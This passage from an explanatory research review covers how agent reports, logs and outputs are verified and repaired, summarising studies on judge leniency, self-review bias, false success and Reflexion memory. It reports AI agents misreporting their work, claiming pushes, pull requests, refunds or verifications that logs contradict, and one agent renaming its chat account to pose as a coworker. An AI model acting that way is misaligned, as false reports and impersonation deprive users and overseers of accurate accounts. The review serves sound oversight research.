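Across the 2,327 sessions with all three sequences, the median repair was exactly zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But repair rose as agents departed from their plans (rank correlation 0.55), and in the sessions where they departed furthest, reports did resemble the plan more than the work.

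The formulas themselves produce part of that rise. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan must also appear in the log, so the repair score can't be above zero. Each skipped step lets the score go higher. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but that doesn't remove this effect, so the correlation probably overstates the drift.

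### A lenient reader of the log

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count unsupported claims. When their matching rules could not place a claim, Claude Haiku 4.5 read the session's logged actions and decided whether any of them supported it. To validate this step, a person judged 99 of the claims without seeing the model's verdicts.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
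| Person: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the person found unsupported. Overall, it agreed with the person on 55 of 99 claims, and the researchers drew no conclusions from its count.

Some of the claims the person rejected look easy to check. One agent reported that it had pushed its changes, but the log contained only file reads, edits and a status check. Another reported that it had created a pull request, when it had only inspected an automated test run and read some files.

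A reader can be lenient even about work it didn't do, as Claude Haiku 4.5 was. But that model belonged to the same family as most of the agents, and the study can't show whether this affected its leniency.

### Misreading, omission and selective quotation

A reader can misread a relevant entry in the record or leave it out. It can also quote selectively, repeating a true part but dropping the part that would change the meaning, as in the linter report based on one filtered line.

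The session study measures omission directly. If the person's judgments were right, it also shows misreading by the model that accepted the 37 claims. It doesn't measure selective quotation, because its omission score treats a failed test run and a routine file search alike. Measuring that would require testing whether reports leave out failures more often than successes.

None of this establishes intent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say explicitly that their results don't show it, and suggest that an agent may be describing a state it believed it had reached. The ratings experiment doesn't show intent either, because a model would overrate its failing patches whether it was covering for itself or misjudging them. Khullar and colleagues found the bias in models they consider very unlikely to be scheming.

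### The same model in a new session

A new session removes the old conversation but uses the same model, which may repeat the mistake. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with questions about medical images. Six small open-weight models judged their own and one another's wrong answers, always in a fresh context and without being told which model had written the answer.

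All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. After allowing for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher for their own. If a model accepted half of the other models' wrong answers, it would accept 70% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.3 and 89% at 8.5. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the question again did not help much, because the model gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time.

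These models had to interpret an image twice. An agent's log often states the answer in words, so a repeated mistake may be less likely there.

A fresh session also did less well than expected in *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of its own work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts).

| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, work only | 28.6% |
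| Same session, first review | 27.1% |
| New session, work and original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

The new session clearly beat only the second review in the same session. An earlier version of the paper reported wider advantages, but Song withdrew those claims after finding that the advantages came from one of three runs and after excluding records that could not be verified. Some of the reviews were in Korean and others in English.

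The new session may have gained so little because the errors were planted afterwards rather than made by the model. Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when models judged their own mistakes.

### A different model

A different model is less likely to repeat the author's errors if it solves problems differently. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that a checker accepted the author's wrong solutions more often when its own solutions were more similar to the author's.

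*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) repeated the planted-error test with other reviewers. GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than Claude Opus 4.6 in a new session, but the two found partly different errors. Together, one review by each model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a more capable reviewer rather than from using two different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

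A second model can also make good work worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed drafts by GPT-5.5 and raised the share of solved problems from 71.6% to 89.7%. GPT-5.5 raised it to 84.5% by reviewing its own drafts. No reviewer improved on Claude's drafts. In the harmful reviews, the reviewer replaced a working draft with one that failed.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports the least encouraging result. Ten current models each reviewed 1,090 pairs of code samples, each pair made up of a wrong version and its correct counterpart. The lenient models, which included four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The strict ones, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The models told the two versions apart in only 4% to 19% of pairs.

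A reader can therefore seem careful when it is only strict. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found a similar pattern when three agents scored research papers written by all three. One agent gave low scores to all the agents' papers and another gave high scores to them all, and these differences were larger than any favouritism the agents showed towards their own papers.

### Giving the reader the log

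A reader who sees only the finished work has to guess how the agent produced it. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agent's trajectory helps a separate reviewer find problems in code. They had GPT-5.6 Sol review 339 pieces of agent-written code containing 882 known problems, which a model had identified by comparing the code with reference solutions.

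| What the reviewer received besides the code | Known problems found | Median cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% | $0.36–0.56 |
| The full trajectory | 25.9% | not given |
| Only the user's and agent's messages | 29.0% | $0.45–0.60 |
| The full trajectory, turned first into a list of questions | 30.4% | $1.13–2.06 |

Reviewers with the full trajectory opened only about a tenth of its text, which may be why having it helped so little. In the last method, the reviewer listed questions before looking at the code and linked each one to the log entries that prompted it. This method did best on the 51 problems that explained why the code failed its tests, finding 40.4% of them, compared with 22.9% from the code alone.

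The gains may partly come from knowing the task, since reviewers with no trajectory had no description of it, while the others received the user's request. The researchers did not count false alarms, so they can't say how many of the extra comments were wrong.

In one case, an agent added a feature to a Python library that converts data, and wrote that developers' custom conversion rules would still work. The reviewer used that claim to decide what to test. It set up a rule that always returned 999, ran the new code and got 1, which proved that the code ignored the rule and the agent's claim was wrong.

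When given only the code, GPT-5.6 Sol found 16% to 17% of the problems in code it had written itself, compared with 24% to 28% in code by the other two models. Giving it the full trajectory slightly lowered its score on its own code. This fits the evidence that models miss their own errors, but GPT-5.6 Sol also left fewer problems in its code, and those may have been harder to find.

### When a program does the checking

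When a program checks a record, for example to count how many tests ran, the result doesn't depend on who wrote the work or how the prompt is worded. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a program's result helps a model decide whether to accept or reject a patch. They gave six older or smaller models different kinds of evidence about patches written by GPT-5.4.

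One patch was supposed to make a web framework reject any value other than true or false. It checked whether the value was in `(True, False)`. Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the patch still accepted 1. The code looked sensible and came with a test, but it failed the project's official test.

Raw logs did little to help reviewers find such gaps. One 32-billion-parameter model that read the full trajectory caught only 17% of the patches that left out required behaviour. Organising the evidence under headings, without checking it, made reviewers reject more patches, both defective and acceptable. GPT-4.1 caught 91% of defective patches when given evidence in this form, but it also rejected 86% of acceptable ones.

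When the researchers added the results of the official tests, five of the six models improved on both measures, and two of them classified all 122 patches correctly. Those same tests had determined which patches counted as correct, so this shows only that a modest model can use a decisive result.

Most developers don't have a hidden set of official tests, so Guo and colleagues had a model write new tests and kept only those that failed before the patch. The system, which also ran automatic checks for coding errors, caught 76% of defective patches but rejected 66% of acceptable ones. Most of the false rejections came from cases that no automatic check had settled, where the model had to decide alone.

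### Cost and lost context

None of these experiments gave all five readers the same logs, so any ranking has to combine results from different tasks.

| Reader | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, same turn | No extra request; full context | Weakest separation of good and bad patches |
| Agent, later turn | Cheap, because the system can reuse stored computation; full context | Still lenient towards its own work |
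| Same model, fresh context | Removes the old conversation; short prompt | May repeat its own errors; lacks the request and the reasons for choices |
| Different model | Finds partly different errors | May be too lenient or too strict; lacks the same context |
| Program | Cheap, repeatable and indifferent to authorship | Answers only questions that someone can express as a rule or test |

A fresh session can use fewer tokens than continuing the old one. Song puts a review at about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 in a typical working session. Adding the log removes much of that saving, and the question-list method used roughly three to six times as many input tokens as a review of the code alone.

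A fresh reader lacks context, but the developer can supply it by sharing the original request, the log and the report, with the agent's own statements marked as claims to test. Making the agent impartial is harder because it can't forget that it wrote the patch. Training might make it a better judge of its own work, as OpenAI attempts to do with confessions, but asking a follow-up question of an agent without that training doesn't provide the same benefit.

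For the web-shop run, a program should check the claims about the tests and the live site. A different model, or the same model in a fresh context, can judge the claim that the agent fixed the rounding "everywhere". The developer can still ask the agent what it tried and where it was unsure, and pass the answers to that model as leads.

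## Testing the present state and repairing the error

The web-shop log accurately records that all 52 tests passed, but customers' receipts are still wrong because none of those tests checks what `receipt.py` prints. Even an accurate log can't show that the result was what the developer needed. The log may also be out of date, since someone could have updated the live site just after the status check at step 10.

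To settle such questions, someone has to test the files, database or service as they are now. If the test fails, the agent or developer has to choose a repair.

### False success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls a run a "false success" when the agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the environment shows otherwise. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it.

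Advani analysed 9,876 published runs by eight models on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. A program had compared the final state of each run with the correct one, and 1,730 runs had failed. Advani labelled the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. A person checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5%.

| Domain | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure or handed over | Unclear |
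|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

Across all three domains, 616 runs were false successes, or 36% of the failures and about 6% of all runs. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% to 79% depending on the model.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer also acts on the system and can see whether a fix has worked. Advani suggests that this second check keeps false success rare there. This is plausible, but τ²-bench has only one such domain, and it may differ from the rest in other ways.

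In the other dataset, AppWorld, agents write code that operates email, payment and shopping apps. Some of these agents end by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani could compare the claim with the outcome without interpreting prose. In 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%), the agent wrote "success". The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o, and the count leaves out runs that stopped without writing a status.

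These failures were hard to detect by reading the transcript. Advani had five language models judge τ²-bench runs, using several prompts and, in one condition, the full task specification. No combination scored above 0.65 AUROC, where 0.5 is random guessing. The judges gave higher completion scores to runs with confident closing language, whether or not the task had succeeded. On AppWorld, where there was no closing message to influence the judges, the best one scored 0.54.

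A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs scored 0.83 on τ²-bench tasks it had not seen in training, and a similar one that counted app calls scored 0.95 on AppWorld. Each relies on learned patterns that tend to accompany failure in its benchmark, and neither checks whether the refund exists, so Advani recommends them only for choosing which runs to inspect.

### Comparing the database

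Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a benchmark built around inspecting the present state. It has 507 tasks set in five fictional businesses. In one task, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room, away from lifts and ice machines. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty, which the guest would discover at check-in.

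Each run starts from the same records, in its own copy of the tools, so a program can attribute every later change to that run. When the conversation ends, the program computes a hash of the whole database and compares it with the hash of the correct final database. To pass the quiet-room task, the booking must contain the request and the support ticket must be closed with the right resolution. Because the hash covers every record, a run that also makes an unwanted change fails the test.

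ThinkingBox does not usually require a particular sequence of tool calls. An agent might open the support ticket first or repeat a lookup after an error and still leave the right records. A language model judges only what a database can't show, such as whether the agent warned a guest that a quiet room depends on availability.

Microsoft ran each of twelve models 20 times on every task, for a total of 121,680 runs. It reported the share of tasks that a model solved at least once, the share that it solved all 20 times, and the average success rate.

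| Model | Average success | Solved at least once | Solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 70.0% | 13.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 84.2% | 3.2% |

If GPT-5.4 had the same 65.4% chance on every task, it would solve a task 20 times in a row with probability $0.654^{20}$, or about 0.02%. It solved a quarter of the tasks 20 times in a row, so it is dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. Trying again often works on the tasks in the middle column, which is encouraging for repair. But someone has to know that the first attempt failed, and GPT-5.4 never solved 45 of the tasks.

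On average, 77.5% of the failed runs contained a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent never recovered, and a reader could find these in the log. In another 12.1%, a tool call succeeded but changed the wrong record or entered the wrong value. The log of such a run correctly reports that the call succeeded, so a reader can find the mistake only by comparing the result with the intended one.

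In a follow-up, Microsoft reported that most failed runs looked finished. It also used the end-state check to train Qwen3.8-27B. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks outside the benchmark, the number of benchmark tasks the model solved on every one of 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107.

### How far an agent can trust its own tests

Agents that work at a command line can test the present state by running the program they wrote or inspecting the files they changed. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how reliable these tests are. They ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, with a harness whose prompt doesn't tell the agent to verify anything.

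A passing test can mean that the work is right or that the test missed an error. To distinguish the two, the researchers had to find out whether the work was right at the moment the agent tested it. They did this for each run as follows:

1. Three language models read the run and marked the first point at which the agent had a complete solution, even a wrong one. They also classified the result of the agent's first round of checks on it.
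2. A program replayed the agent's recorded commands in a fresh environment and stopped at that point.
3. The benchmark's official tests, which the agent never saw, graded the rebuilt state.

The replay produced a valid grade in 98% of attempts. The variable $y_c$ is 1 if the first complete solution was correct and 0 otherwise, and $y_f$ is the same judgment at the end of the run. The outcome of the agent's own checks, $z$, is "error", "no error" or "unresolved".

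In one run, GLM-5.2 had to complete a formal proof that $n + m = m + n$. Its first full proof was wrong, so $y_c = 0$. When the agent compiled it, the compiler reported an error on line 13, so $z$ was "error". The agent changed the faulty step and compiled the proof again. The final version passed the official tests, so $y_f = 1$.

These are the averages over the ten models.

| Question | Measure | Average | Range |
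|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent check a complete solution? | Share of complete solutions checked | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| Do the checks expose a wrong solution? | $\Pr(z=\text{error}\mid y_c=0)$ | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| If the checks show an error, is there one? | $\Pr(y_c=0\mid z=\text{error})$ | 92.7% | 85.5–98.7% |
| Does a correct solution pass? | $\Pr(z=\text{no error}\mid y_c=1)$ | 90.3% | 86.8–93.1% |
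| If the checks pass, is the solution correct? | $\Pr(y_c=1\mid z=\text{no error})$ | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |
| Does the agent repair an exposed error? | $\Pr(y_f=1\mid y_c=0,\,z=\text{error})$ | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |

Of 100 first solutions, about 32 were right and 68 were wrong. The checks passed roughly 29 of the right ones and 26 of the wrong ones, so a solution that passed was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Even an accurate log entry showing that an agent's own tests passed may therefore be weak evidence that the work is right.

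Agents also struggled to repair errors that a check had exposed. Under the labelling rules, an error counted as exposed if the output visibly contradicted a requirement, even if the agent overlooked it at first. Some repairs may therefore have failed because the agent missed the error in the output, while in other cases the agent presumably understood the problem but couldn't solve it.

The stronger models were better at repair but not at detection:

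| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions exposed | Exposed errors repaired | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 32.7% | 46.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 78.7% |

One likely reason is that a strong model avoids obvious errors, so its remaining errors are harder to expose. Across the ten models, repair success and final accuracy were almost perfectly correlated (0.98). This doesn't prove that better repair caused the higher accuracy, because a capable model should be good at both, and each successful repair also counts towards the final score.

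Even with these weaknesses, the work after the first complete solution raised average accuracy from 31.9% to 57.3%. The starting figure may be a little low, because the researchers counted the first complete attempt even if the agent called it preliminary. They also used language models to find that attempt, and all three models marked exactly the same point in only about 74% of runs.

### Training on the agent's own mistakes

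Luo and colleagues then tried to teach smaller models to check and repair better. The usual method, full-trajectory distillation, trains a small "student" model to imitate complete runs by a stronger "teacher". The student therefore learns from repairs of the teacher's errors, which may not resemble its own.

In Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD), the student works until it has a complete solution. The teacher then takes over with the same history and files, checks the solution, repairs any fault and checks again. The researchers kept only runs that ended in a correct solution, and trained the student only on the teacher's part. They deleted the instruction telling the teacher to verify, so the student would learn to verify without being told.

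Both methods used the same tasks and number of examples. The figures below are the share of tasks solved. The training did not include SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

| Student and benchmark | Before training | Full teacher runs | SCVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, TerminalBench | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, TerminalBench | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, TerminalBench | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
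| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

SCVD did better in every row and largely avoided the damage that full teacher runs did on the unfamiliar benchmark. To test whether the source of the mistakes mattered, the researchers trained the 9B model on four sets of runs that differed only in which model had started them. It solved 33.3% of tasks when it had started the runs itself and 29.2% when the teacher had. Results varied by one to five points between repeats, so this 4.1-point gap is modest evidence that the source matters.

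Only part of SCVD's gain came from better checking and repair. On average, it raised the accuracy of first solutions by 5.5 points and the net improvement from first to final solution by 7.2 points. The second figure doesn't separate finding more errors from repairing more of those found. The trained models turned a correct first solution into a wrong final one in fewer than 2% of runs.

### Contrary evidence in failed runs

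Sometimes no new test is needed because an earlier tool output already contradicts the mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) looks for such evidence in 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs came from the failure-attribution benchmark Who&When.

In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only 7 of these. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued without acting on it. One agent assigned to verify some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

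An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and agents retried, replanned or otherwise responded in 34. None of these responses fully corrected the faulty belief or data, and only four corrected part of it. Typically, an agent noticed that it was in a loop and chose a different next action, but kept the false belief that had caused the loop.

These figures can't show how often agents correct themselves, because the sample contains only failures. A run in which an agent used the evidence well would probably have succeeded and been left out. All the labels also came from a language model, and the researchers had not yet checked them against a person's.

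Wang and colleagues also estimated which repairs would have worked. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the error came from the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have made the same error again after being restored. In the other four, the error had spread to state that the agents shared.

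In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by hand-designed teams, the model provider's content filter crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. This fault is in how the harness handles a crash, so correcting the agents' beliefs or improving their reasoning would not repair it.

### When to step in

An agent may fix its own error without help, so a developer who sees one in a running task could wait. Duan and colleagues found that agents fixed 725 of 1,403 errors unaided across 1,259 runs. Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, but the desktop and web runs used different agents and models, so the gap may not come from the tasks.

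Recovery was usually quick, taking a median of two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the slowest took 78 steps. Agents tended to recognise an error within about a step, but the time they needed to correct it varied much more. In 172 of the recoveries, the agent showed no clear sign of having recognised the error and carried on with the task in a way that resolved it.

Recovering from only some errors did little to help agents complete tasks. They completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably account for part of the higher rate with full recovery, because they should make both recovery and completion more likely.

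Wang and colleagues use a small model to show why recovery matters more in long runs. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or lost for good. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$. A contaminated run recovers with probability $r$ or is lost with probability $b$. If $c_t$ and $x_t$ are the chances that a run is clean or contaminated after $t$ steps, then

$$c_{t+1}=(1-q)\,c_t+r\,x_t,\qquad x_{t+1}=q\,c_t+(1-r-b)\,x_t,$$

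and the chance that the run has survived so far is $c_t+x_t$.

With $q=0.03$ and $b=0.05$, only about 10% of runs survive 100 steps if agents never recover from errors. If they recover from a quarter of errors at each step, about 60% survive. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

To decide between waiting and helping, Duan and colleagues trained a system to predict whether an agent would recover from an error. For the three models they tested, it identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agents never fixed, compared with 44% to 57% for a language model given just the recent steps. They did not test whether stepping in at those points would have helped.

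Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They took 1,864 runs by two open-weight models, inserted advice after each step in turn, and let the agent continue to the end, which produced about 82,000 continuations. The advice came from the agent's own reflection, a stronger model, a list of mistakes from other runs, or a critic that inspected the environment.

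The critic most closely resembles the checks described so far. It worked in a copy of the environment, restored to the step in question. It was instructed to stop pursuing the task and compare the agent's work with the live state of the apps, using as many steps as necessary but changing nothing. If it found a fault, it sent the agent a critique and a corrected next action; otherwise, it sent nothing.

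All four kinds of advice could do harm. On AppWorld, advice at a random step lowered the average score of runs that would have succeeded by up to 0.14 points out of 1 for one model and 0.32 for the other. Part of the drop may come from restarting the run, because a run that already has full marks can't improve but can get worse. A system that used the list of past mistakes did better than one that used the critic, perhaps because the critic ran on the same model as the agent.

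In runs that advice could rescue, it helped most in the middle, but the first step that a judge considered wrong was usually in the last third. Advice also helped less after a step judged wrong than after one judged correct. Finding the error and choosing where to resume are therefore different problems, which may help explain why TRAJDEBUG's more accurate error locations improved retries only slightly.

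Li and colleagues used the continuations to train a monitor that estimates from the agent's uncertainty where advice would help and limits how often it disturbs runs that are going well. The monitor raised scores in all twelve settings they tried, by an average of 7.8 points. By contrast, advising one of the models on every AppWorld run lowered its score by 9.9 points. A developer with a reliable test of the end state can use a simpler safeguard and leave a finished run alone if it passes.

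### Choosing a repair

Once a test has shown a fault, the best repair depends mainly on how far the fault has spread and whether anyone outside the agent's environment has seen its effects.

| Repair | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the report | The work is good enough, or the agent may not change it further | The fault remains |
| Patch the present state | The fault is local and most later work is sound | The belief behind the fault remains too |
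| Roll back and retry | Much later work depends on the fault, and a snapshot covers everything affected | The agent repeats its plan, or repeats an outside action |
| Undo outside effects | The service offers a reversing action, such as a refund | The reversal fails or comes too late |
| Ask a person | The action is irreversible, the instructions are unclear or the agent lacks permission | The person misses the fault |

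Correcting the report takes little effort and is nearly always right, whatever else the agent does. In the web shop, the agent should tell the developer at once that receipts are still wrong, even if the repair takes another hour.

The agent should patch `receipt.py` rather than return to step 1, because its other two edits are sound and starting over would discard them. It should also stop assuming that a search for `round(` finds all the rounding, or it may miss a fourth file. It should then add a test that compares a receipt with its invoice, confirm that the test fails on the old code, and run it again with the other 52 tests after the edit.

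Rolling back makes more sense when later steps build on a mistake. The agent should restart with information it lacked the first time, such as the failed test or a corrected task description, because otherwise it may follow the same plan. A plain retry can still succeed by chance, as the ThinkingBox results show, provided an independent test decides which attempt to keep.

Restoring a snapshot reverts only what was saved in it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring a snapshot of the agent's memory would end the waiting but leave the account with the wrong name.

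If an agent gets no reply after an outside action, retrying may duplicate the action. When a payment service doesn't respond, for example, the payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and the confirmation was lost. In UndoBench, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues cite, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Before retrying, the agent should check with the service whether the action went through.

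A service can also recognise a repeated request by a unique key and ignore the second copy. In another benchmark, LIMBO, adding such keys lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The harness should create the key from something stable, such as the order number. A model may word a repeated request differently, so a key based on the wording might not match.

Delaying the outside action is better still. Some harnesses hold outgoing messages and payments in a queue until the checks pass, so a rollback can delete them. This doesn't work when the agent needs a reply before it can continue.

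An agent should ask a person when it can't tell which outcome the user wants, or when a mistake would be permanent. The person needs the evidence as well as the question. In a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, which Wang and colleagues also cite, participants ran generic checks, so they were confident while missing silent defects. A question like "The receipt prints €3.00 and the invoice €3.01; which is right?" gives the person something specific to decide, whereas "Approve this change?" invites a quick yes.

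### A rollback that leaves an email behind

Suppose the web-shop developer asks the agent to fix `receipt.py` and email the correct total to a customer who bought three items at €1.004 each. The shop should add the prices before rounding, which gives €3.01. Before the agent starts, the harness saves a snapshot of the files and the agent's context.

The agent writes code that rounds each item first. It saves a total of €3.00 in `corrections.csv` and emails that figure to the customer. The mail service accepts the message and returns the identifier `m-71`. The agent runs a test only after this, comparing the receipt with the invoice, and the test fails. The harness restores the snapshot.

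| | `receipt.py` | `corrections.csv` | Customer's inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Old code | No file | Empty |
| After the email | Rounds each item | €3.00 | "Your correct total is €3.00" |
| After the rollback | Old code | No file | "Your correct total is €3.00" |

The files are back to their earlier state, but the customer still has the email. The agent's context has gone back too, so it no longer has a record of the agent sending that email. If the agent now fixes the code properly and follows its original instructions, it will send a second email with a total of €3.01. The customer will then have two emails, each with a total presented as correct, and nothing to indicate which is right.

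A key based on the order number would stop the second email, but the customer would still have the wrong figure. The agent needs to send a different message, so it has to know about the first email. The harness should therefore keep its log outside the snapshot and, before the agent resumes, show it any outside actions taken since the snapshot.

After reading the entry for `m-71`, the agent can repair the code, run the test and check with the mail service whether the first message went out. It can then write: "Our earlier email gave your total as €3.00. That was a mistake, and the correct total is €3.01." Its report to the developer should mention both emails, because a diff of the files would show only the fix.

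## Learning from past runs

Even after the web shop is repaired, a new session starts with the same model weights and nothing in its context about `receipt.py`, so the agent may again search only for `round(`. A developer can save the lesson as text that the agent reads before later tasks, or use it in training, which changes the model's weights.

A developer can read and delete a bad lesson that is saved as text, but not one that training has spread across a model's weights. Both methods also depend on correctly identifying what went wrong, and models that read failed runs often pick the wrong step as the cause.

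### Reflexion

The text method goes back to *Reflexion*, which splits the work between an actor, an evaluator and a model that writes reflections:

1. The actor attempts the task.
2. The evaluator scores the attempt, using an answer key, a hand-written rule, a set of tests or another language model.
3. If the attempt failed, the reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections. It writes down what went wrong and what to do next.
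4. The system adds this text to a memory that holds the last one to three reflections.
5. The task starts again from the beginning, with the memory in the actor's context.

In one example from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp, and both are on desk 1. It picks up the mug, walks to desk 2, which has no lamp, and tries twice to use a lamp there. In its reflection, it writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp is on desk 1. On its second attempt, it goes straight to desk 1, picks up the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

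The agent took the mug first both times, so the order was not the problem. The useful part of the reflection was the lamp's location, which came from a tool output.

Reflexion's best-known result is from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. GPT-4 solved 80% of them alone and 91% with Reflexion, a record in 2023. The agent wrote and ran up to six tests of its own for each problem, so this result didn't depend on an answer key, unlike the question-answering experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised.

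A smaller experiment on 50 hard problems in the language Rust separated the tests from the reflection.

| Agent runs its own tests | Agent writes a reflection | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Eight percentage points amounts to only four problems, so these differences are rough. They are consistent with later research on self-correction, in which models without outside evidence often changed correct answers to wrong ones.

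Reflexion also fails when the tests are poor. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, GPT-4 scored 77.1% with Reflexion and 80.1% without it. Of the solutions that passed the agent's own tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The loop stops when the tests pass, so the agent never reflected on those errors. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the researchers stopped after four attempts because the agent showed no sign of improving.

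The models are old, but developers still use the loop. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that uses it and keeps at most three reflections.

### Rules shared between tasks

A Reflexion memory helps only with another attempt at the same task. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to new tasks by having a model write general rules.

ExpeL first collects runs on training tasks, using Reflexion to retry the failures. A model then compares a failed run with a successful run of the same task, or looks for patterns across several successful runs. It can add a rule to a shared list, edit an existing rule, or vote for or against one. A new rule starts with a score of two. Each edit or vote in favour adds one, each vote against subtracts one, and ExpeL deletes any rule that reaches zero. On a new task, the agent gets the whole list and the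 most similar successful runs, and it has one attempt.

Suppose the web-shop agent had learned the rule "search for `round(` to find all the rounding" from a shop where that worked. The rule would enter the list with a score of two and stay on it until the votes against it outweighed its support.

With GPT-3.5 as the agent, ExpeL raised success on ALFWorld from 40% to 59% and on the question set HotpotQA from 28% to 39%. On ALFWorld, past runs alone gave 55% and rules alone gave 50%. Rules alone were more useful on HotpotQA, where they gave 36%, compared with 31% for past runs alone.

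Zhao and colleagues also tried giving the rule-writing model the agent's own reflections on its failures. The HotpotQA score fell from 39% to 29%, close to the score without any learning. They suspect that some reflections contained invented details that misled the rule-writing model.

### False memories

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) looked for such inventions in the public logs of Reflexion runs. They define memory confabulation as a false diagnosis that an agent stores and keeps acting on, even though the task description at the start of every attempt contradicts it.

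To find memories that had stopped changing, they defined a reflection repetition rate. If a memory $M$ contains the reflections $r_0, r_1, \dots, r_n$, then

$$\text{RRR}=\frac{\big|\{\,r_i : i\ge 1,\ \text{sim}(r_i,r_j)\ge 0.85 \text{ for some } j<i\,\}\big|}{|M|-1},$$

where $\text{sim}$ measures how closely two pieces of text match, from 0 to 1. The rate is the share of reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one. Here is an invented memory with four entries:

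| Reflection | Near-copy of an earlier one? |
|---|---|
| $r_0$: Find the tomato, then go to the microwave. | (first entry) |
| $r_1$: Find the tomato, and then go to the microwave. | Yes |
| $r_2$: Check every cabinet before trying the countertop. | No |
| $r_3$: Find the tomato, then go to the microwave again. | Yes |

Two of the three later entries are near-copies, so the rate is about 0.67. Dixit and colleagues call a memory frozen if its rate is at least 0.5.

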